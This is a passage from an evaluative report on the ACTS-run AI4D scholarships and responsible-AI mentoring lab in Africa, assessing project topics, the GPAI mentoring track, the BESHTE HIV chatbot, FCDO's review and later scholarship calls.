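Leggesse, whom ACTS calls Elias Sime in its testimonials, described how lack of money forces doctoral students in Ethiopia and elsewhere to change their topic, take longer or drop out. Leggesse was talking about students in general and did not claim to have been about to drop out. The closest to a personal case is Jennifer Batamuliza, the Rwandan student who could not have paid for the research without the award. Houetohossou and Gloria Tahi, who both studied in Benin, thanked the funders but talked mainly about what AI could do for Africa.

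ACTS chose these testimonials for its own publications. None is critical, although ACTS admitted paying some researchers late, and none comes from a scholar who gave up. They are good evidence that the money mattered to the scholars quoted, but they cannot show how many would have finished without it.

### Responsible AI as a research topic

The scholarships were meant to support "responsible" AI, and ACTS required it of every project, but few scholars made it their research topic. Of the 30 projects, 25 apply machine learning or related methods to a development problem such as crop disease. Three others improve computing or wireless networks, and two are about protecting data.

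Two scholars worked on data protection, Doudou Dione for medical devices in Senegal and Batamuliza for smart electricity meters. Both projects rely mainly on cryptography. Machine learning does not appear in either of the research objectives listed for Batamuliza, who was the scheme's first graduate.

Three of the 25 applied projects are directly about inclusion. One is Koné's work on Dioula. In the second, Susan Okeyo in Kenya proposed using satellite crop data to assess farmers with no credit history. In the third, Mesfin Fikre Woldmariam in Ethiopia wanted to improve how people are selected for aid. In another project, Claudia Abineza in Rwanda planned a lung disease model whose predictions doctors could interpret.

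No project studies AI policy or social bias in AI systems. The only one with "bias" in its objectives, Ronald Opio's in Uganda, corrects errors in an atmospheric model. Twenty-eight entries include a promise of "policy recommendations", but the wording is nearly the same each time and probably came from a template.

The applied projects can reasonably be counted as responsible AI. AI4D described the scheme's purpose as responsible innovation for the Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending hunger and improving health. FCDO wants experts in developing countries to "develop their own solutions to development challenges". Responsibility can also lie in how researchers build a system. Semedo's team asked farmers to help check the images, chose a model that would run on modest equipment and offered biological as well as chemical controls. Scholars could take courses on ethics and gender.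 ACTS reports that the Mombasa summer school included a call for students, supervisors and partners to align their projects with ethical standards and human rights.

A system can be useful without being safe or fair. IDRC's definition of responsible AI requires both, along with respect for rights, but few of the projects' stated objectives include checking for any of these. Mariame Niang in Senegal, for example, proposed tracking phone users inside shopping centres and on campuses by their Wi-Fi signals. The entry discusses accuracy at length but does not mention privacy or consent. Surveillance was one of the dangers that led IDRC to insist on responsible AI.

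Woldmariam's proposal describes local officials who put undeserving or even invented people on aid lists and share the money. The planned model would classify applicants as vulnerable, needy, less needy or not needy. This could reduce fraud, but the model would learn from examples that people have already classified, and if those come from the officials' own lists, it will reproduce their favouritism. The project's entry does not explain where the examples would come from or how a family could challenge a wrong decision.

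The objection is therefore strongest for systems that make judgements about people. A family wrongly classed as "not needy" may get no aid at all, whereas a farmer who gets the wrong name for a caterpillar may lose part of a crop but can still ask someone else. For most of the agricultural projects, local data and honest testing achieve much of what responsible AI requires. Projects on aid, credit, health and tracking also needed explicit work on fairness and privacy. The compendium contains little of this work, though its entries are short and some of the theses may go further.

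## The mentoring lab and scholarships after 2024

ACTS's current AI4D work belongs to the programme's second phase, which IDRC has run with FCDO since 2024. ACTS still awards scholarships, now to women and people with disabilities. It has also begun mentoring developers who have, or nearly have, an AI product, so that more people can use it safely. It runs both the scholarships and the mentoring through the Lab for the Ethics, Policy and Scaling of Responsible AI (LEPSAI).

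The programme's annual review, FCDO's *AI for Development* (April 2025), is the fullest account of the lab's first year. FCDO's own programme staff led the review, so it is not an independent assessment.

### Why IDRC set up the lab

In early 2024 IDRC commissioned Genesis Analytics, a consultancy, to evaluate the first phase and advise on the second. The evaluation does not seem to be public, so FCDO's summary is the main guide to it. The evaluators saw AI4D as an early investor in African AI and a champion of its ethical use. FCDO concluded that in the second phase AI4D should connect its partners better with one another, with governments and companies, and with people who needed their skills and products. It also saw gaps between the principles of responsible AI and what developers did in practice.

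FCDO lists the decision to have ACTS mentor AI4D's innovators among four changes that followed. IDRC also paid for closer coordination among the policy hubs and among the university labs, and redesigned the innovation networks to do more research. FCDO explicitly credits the evaluators only with the redesign of the networks, so the idea of a mentoring lab may have come from IDRC or ACTS. In its grant summary, IDRC explains that African AI needed to move from ideas and prototypes to products that solve real problems.

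In March 2024, Genesis Analytics also published *AI in Africa*, a study that is easy to mistake for the evaluation. The study covers the state and needs of African AI in general, and estimates that the continent has about 2.5 per cent of the global AI market.

### Mentors and tools

IDRC's grant of CAD 1,977,900 lasts 48 months. The mentoring and scholarship projects started in July 2024, so the grant probably runs until mid-2028. IDRC expects the lab to mentor innovators, write a framework for responsible AI that suits African conditions, describe promising products that are ready to scale, and study how responsible AI products scale.

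Scaling means reaching more users, moving into new places or adding new uses, and each can make a safe product unsafe. Howson (2024), in *Scaling Responsible AI Solutions*, gives the example of a weather model trained on one region's records that would be inaccurate in a different climate. A larger and more varied group of users also makes any bias in the data more serious, and a new country may have different privacy laws.

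Howson wrote the report for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body that has since become part of the OECD. GPAI had run a mentoring scheme for AI developers since 2023. In 2024 it added an African track, which IDRC funded through AI4D. CEIMIA, a Montreal centre, coordinated the track with Winston Ojenge of ACTS. FCDO describes LEPSAI's mentors as coming from this GPAI scheme.

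Thirty-one African teams applied and GPAI chose 13. Between June and November 2024, each team had six formal sessions with its mentors. They first identified the main obstacle to scaling the product responsibly, then wrote a plan for overcoming it, with steps, a timeline and measures of progress.

The advice was often practical. A Zambian team was building solar-powered devices to detect wild animals near villages, and had to deal with the risk that the devices would record people too. In Cameroon, developers of an app for digitising town hall records had no real records to work with, so their mentors told them to find partner town halls as soon as possible.

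The ACTS scholarships had helped to supply the mentoring scheme with people. Two former scholars were now mentors: Ismaël Koné, who had planned translation models for Dioula, and Mesfin Fikre, who had worked on selecting people for aid. Another, Brian Halubanza, known for the locust monitor, was on the Zambian wildlife team. The pool was small, and two of the 15 African mentors, Lawrence Nderu and Ugochi Okengwu, also belonged to teams that received mentoring.

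ACTS (2025) announced on 29 April that its own mentoring programme had begun, with help from Gender at Work and Ladysmith, which specialise in gender and inclusion. The format differs somewhat from GPAI's. According to AI4D's *Responsible AI Collaborators Initiative*, each innovator works with one mentor on responsible AI and another on gender, disability and inclusion. They decide how often to meet, but AI4D recommends at least once a month. The mentors also meet their trainers every quarter to discuss difficult cases. ACTS planned for the programme to cover agriculture, health, education, climate and gender.

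FCDO reported that the lab was equipping mentors with a "responsible AI audit tool" from GIZ, the German development agency. This is probably GIZ's *Responsible AI Assessments* (2024), a step-by-step method for finding and reducing possible harms and biases in an AI system. GIZ tested the method on seven AI activities in six countries, according to IRCAI (2025), an AI research centre. ACTS describes mentors using an assessment tool to discuss ethical problems with developers and decide what to do about them. It does not mention a pass mark, so the process may be less strict than the word "audit" suggests.

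By April 2025 the lab also had a draft template for a mentoring playbook. FCDO called the mentoring process "truly unique and innovative" because it knew of no literature on how such tools worked in practice, especially in Africa. That claim was too strong, since GPAI had already published Howson's account of 13 African teams in November 2024.

FCDO reports that the lab soon moved from three tiers of mentoring to a mixture of two and three, to give mentors and innovators more direct contact. FCDO does not define the tiers, but they are probably the trainers, mentors and developers that ACTS distinguishes between. According to FCDO, an unnamed grantee suggested the new structure and also asked for changes to the scholarship calls. The grantee was almost certainly LEPSAI, the only one that FCDO describes as running both mentoring and scholarships.

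### BESHTE, a chatbot about HIV

One of the 13 teams, from the University of Embu in Kenya, had built BESHTE (slang for "best friend"), a chatbot that answers young people's questions about HIV and encourages them to get tested. HASH, AI4D's network for sexual, reproductive and maternal health, funded it during the first phase. Adolescents and young adults account for 40 per cent of new HIV infections in Kenya, according to AI4D's *Helping young people become HIV-aware in Kenya* (2025), and stigma keeps many of them away from clinics.

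The researchers first interviewed more than 200 students at eight secondary schools and about 100 at universities to find out what young people wanted to know, as Marilyn Ronoh, one of the developers, explained in Nation.Africa's *Dr Ronoh, the don combating HIV with 'Beshte'*. Students would hesitate to ask an adult some of the questions, such as whether washing with Coca-Cola could cure HIV.

BESHTE works in English, Swahili and Sheng, a slang that mixes the two. Team members wrote its replies and a counsellor checked each one, according to The Global Health Network's *Vision*, a profile of the project. The team did not use a large language model, the kind of AI behind most recent chatbots, to compose them. The software presumably works out what a user is asking and chooses a suitable reply.

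This makes BESHTE safer, because it cannot invent medical advice, but it also makes it harder to scale, because someone has to write and check more replies for every new topic or language. The team had to expand its material because users in the first trial wanted answers about sexual and reproductive health in general.

That trial involved 100 young people. FCDO later reported that 500 people in high schools and universities had used the chatbot. The developers had expected mostly female users, but 55 per cent were male. One student, Peter Waveru, told The Global Health Network that BESHTE had urged him to get tested after unprotected sex and listed places to go. He chose a clinic where nobody knew him, and the test was negative. His case is a good example of how the chatbot should work, but no published figures show how many users got tested or whether the chatbot increased testing.

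BESHTE went through GPAI's African track in 2024, and FCDO reported in April 2025 that AI4D had connected it to the mentoring that ACTS manages. Five months later, AI4D reported that the chatbot was available online but the team was still looking for support. The team wanted to bring it into schools, add referrals to counselling for users with HIV, include more languages and perhaps expand to other East African countries. They had raised money for another pilot, with 60 employed young people. AI4D's summary does not mention the mentoring, so its effect is unclear.

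BESHTE may also have a limited future as a separate product. Most of HASH's first-phase projects were chatbots for different groups. FCDO says HASH will use what it learned from them to build a single, more capable assistant that several countries can adopt. The Embu team's work could then spread through that assistant, even if BESHTE itself does not.

### Thirteen innovators and no score for scaling

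FCDO gives different impressions of the lab's results. It writes in its overview that LEPSAI "is supporting 13 African AI innovators", but in its section on value for money that the lab has already "supported" them with scaling. In its results table, FCDO counts only one innovation supported in scaling across the whole programme. This is probably the messaging service for mothers run by Jacaranda Health, since FCDO elsewhere names that service as AI4D's only scaled innovation.

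The 13 innovators are most likely the 13 teams in GPAI's African track. The number is the same, both accounts include BESHTE, and FCDO's list of sectors (health, climate and environment, education and agriculture) fits the teams' projects. ACTS also did not announce the start of its own programme until two weeks after the date of FCDO's review. If they are the same teams, ACTS shares the credit with CEIMIA and GPAI, which ran the scheme with it.

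FCDO gave AI4D an overall score of A+, meaning better than expected. It set no target for scaling and gave it a weight of zero in the score, because it did not expect any innovation to scale in the first year. This was reasonable for a lab that had only just started, but it means the A+ is not evidence for or against ACTS's mentoring.

The number of teams mentored also does not show that any project scaled, because scaling takes users, money and a working product as well as the advice and plan that mentoring provides. GPAI asked for teams that had reached at least the pilot stage, but several seem to have been at an earlier stage. After the mentoring, a Nigerian team still planned to build its first model for detecting leaf disease. The Cameroonian team hoped to have a complete prototype in 2025, and a team in Burkina Faso was preparing to pilot its health assistant.

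The teams praised the programme, and Howson reports that some had written data policies or approached ministries. These are useful steps, but the teams were describing their own progress to the organisation that had helped them. GPAI planned to check later whether they had met their targets, which would be better evidence. A comparison with the 18 African teams that GPAI turned down would be better still, though it would need to account for GPAI probably having chosen the stronger applicants.

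ACTS has since opened a competition for more developed products. Its *Call for Applications* (2025), open from 4 July to 4 September, offered US$100,000 to innovators whose products were already in use, for projects lasting up to a year. Applicants had to show that their product worked among its intended users, and ACTS excluded pilot-stage products. Many of the teams that GPAI mentored in 2024 would not have qualified. Winners would also receive mentoring and an outside assessment of the risks to users. ACTS does not seem to have announced the winners, but their user numbers before and after the award would be a much better test of the lab than the number of people it has mentored.

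FCDO does not appear to have published a 2026 review as of December 2026, though that review should have shown whether any of this was working. An ICTworks article on FCDO's March 2026 budget still refers to a "most recent published annual review" with a score of A+, which matches the 2025 review.

### Scholarships for women and people with disabilities

LEPSAI's first scholarship call, which ran from 5 November 2024 to 5 January 2025, was open only to people with disabilities. FCDO reports that ACTS planned seven awards, four for doctoral students and three for early career academics. None of the 19 graduate students and postgraduates AI4D supported in the year to March 2025 had a disability.

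ACTS's *AI4D Africa Scholarship Enhancing Doctoral and Early Career Research in Artificial Intelligence* lists awards of up to $28,000 over two years for doctoral students, with $4,000 for tuition and $24,000 for research. As in 2021, the students had to have finished their coursework and have an approved proposal. Early career academics could receive up to $41,500, down from $68,000 in 2021. Most of the cut was in equipment funding, which fell from $30,000 to $10,000. Each academic was now to bring in two master's students and no doctoral student. At these rates, the seven awards would cost at most $236,500.

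Applicants could come from 44 countries. These included Kenya and Nigeria, which the 2022 call had left out, but not South Africa. Applicants needed a disability certificate or similar document. ACTS aimed to give at least half of the places to women.

Few women with disabilities applied. ACTS opened a second call on 14 January 2025, nine days after the first had closed, which ran until 14 March. This call, *AI4D Scholarship Enhancing Doctoral and Early Career Research in Artificial Intelligence*, offered the same amounts to women with or without a disability. ACTS then evaluated the applications from women and from people with disabilities together. FCDO says it did so because of the low number of women with disabilities.

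Combining the two groups makes it easier to fill the places, but it does not necessarily help the women who prompted the change. ACTS could meet a target for women and a target for people with disabilities without supporting any women with disabilities. FCDO does not explain why so few women with disabilities applied, but the terms of the award may have been part of the reason. Under "accessibility support", ACTS offered scholars toolkits on AI ethics, and the budget had no separate money for assistive devices, interpreters or personal assistants. The requirement to be well into a doctorate in AI must also have ruled out many people who had faced obstacles earlier in their education.

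ACTS took more care over responsible AI than in the first phase, when few scholars' stated objectives included fairness, safety or privacy. Both calls asked applicants to define their problem with the people affected, plan their data collection carefully and try to put the results to use after their studies. Each scholar would also have a mentor for responsible scaling. But this help comes late for doctoral students, whose universities have already approved their research plans. The Zambian wildlife team told Howson that the main lesson of its mentoring was to consider responsible AI from the start, since ethical problems are harder to fix later.

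The published information on recipients is mainly about women. ACTS's *AI4D Scholarship Recipients* (2026) covers researchers in Botswana, Cameroon, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and Uganda. Some are building speech recognition for Dholuo and Fulfulde, which most speech software does not serve well. Others are working on tools to diagnose HIV and skin cancer or to predict when mining and oil equipment will need repair. None of the seven countries is Portuguese-speaking, although ACTS had again promised to strive for an even split among the three language groups.

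ACTS's summary of the recipients does not include a total. ACTS planned 20 places, seven of them for people with disabilities. If people with disabilities filled all seven, 13 would remain for the women's call. FCDO had promised to report the results of the disability call in its next annual review, so it is still unclear how many of those seven awards ACTS made.

At the published maximums, 20 scholarships would cost between $560,000 and $830,000, depending on how many went to academics. The LEPSAI grant was worth about US$1.4 million at mid-2024 exchange rates, so the scholarships could use roughly 40 to 60 per cent of it if it funds them. Applicants wrote to a LEPSAI email address, and FCDO treats the scholarships as the lab's work. But IDRC does not list them among the grant's purposes, so they may have separate funding.

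### The ACTS AI Institute

ACTS launched its AI institute online in July 2025, according to Briton in *Africa*. ACTS's *Africa Marks a Historic Step towards Ethical AI Development* explains that the institute had been the centre's Digital Economy Programme until January 2025. Ojenge, who had coordinated the African mentoring track, became the institute's head.

The institute has five areas of work: responsible AI solutions, AI policy and governance, AI and jobs, capacity building, and data science. Kathryn Toure, IDRC's director for sub-Saharan Africa, said at the launch that the institute built on AI4D's support, and singled out the scholarships. Tom Ogada, the head of ACTS, said the institute drew on five years of AI projects and would let ACTS do the same work better and more widely. The mentoring and scholarships give the institute a base in responsible AI and capacity building. ACTS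 has published less about its plans for jobs and data science.

Policy should be the easiest area for ACTS, which has advised African governments on technology since 1988. At the launch, Ojenge said the institute was already researching and developing African policy, standards and ethics for AI. As of December 2026, however, the ACTS AI Institute does not seem to have published a policy paper for governments. Its website gives most prominence to practical resources for developers: a playbook for scaling responsible AI, an assessment tool and a shared space for innovators to learn from one another. AI4D pays other organisations, including CIPIT in Nairobi, to run its policy hubs, so ACTS has had less money and less reason to do policy work within the programme. The scholarship calls include training in writing policy briefs, and the institute's first policy publications may come from the scholars.
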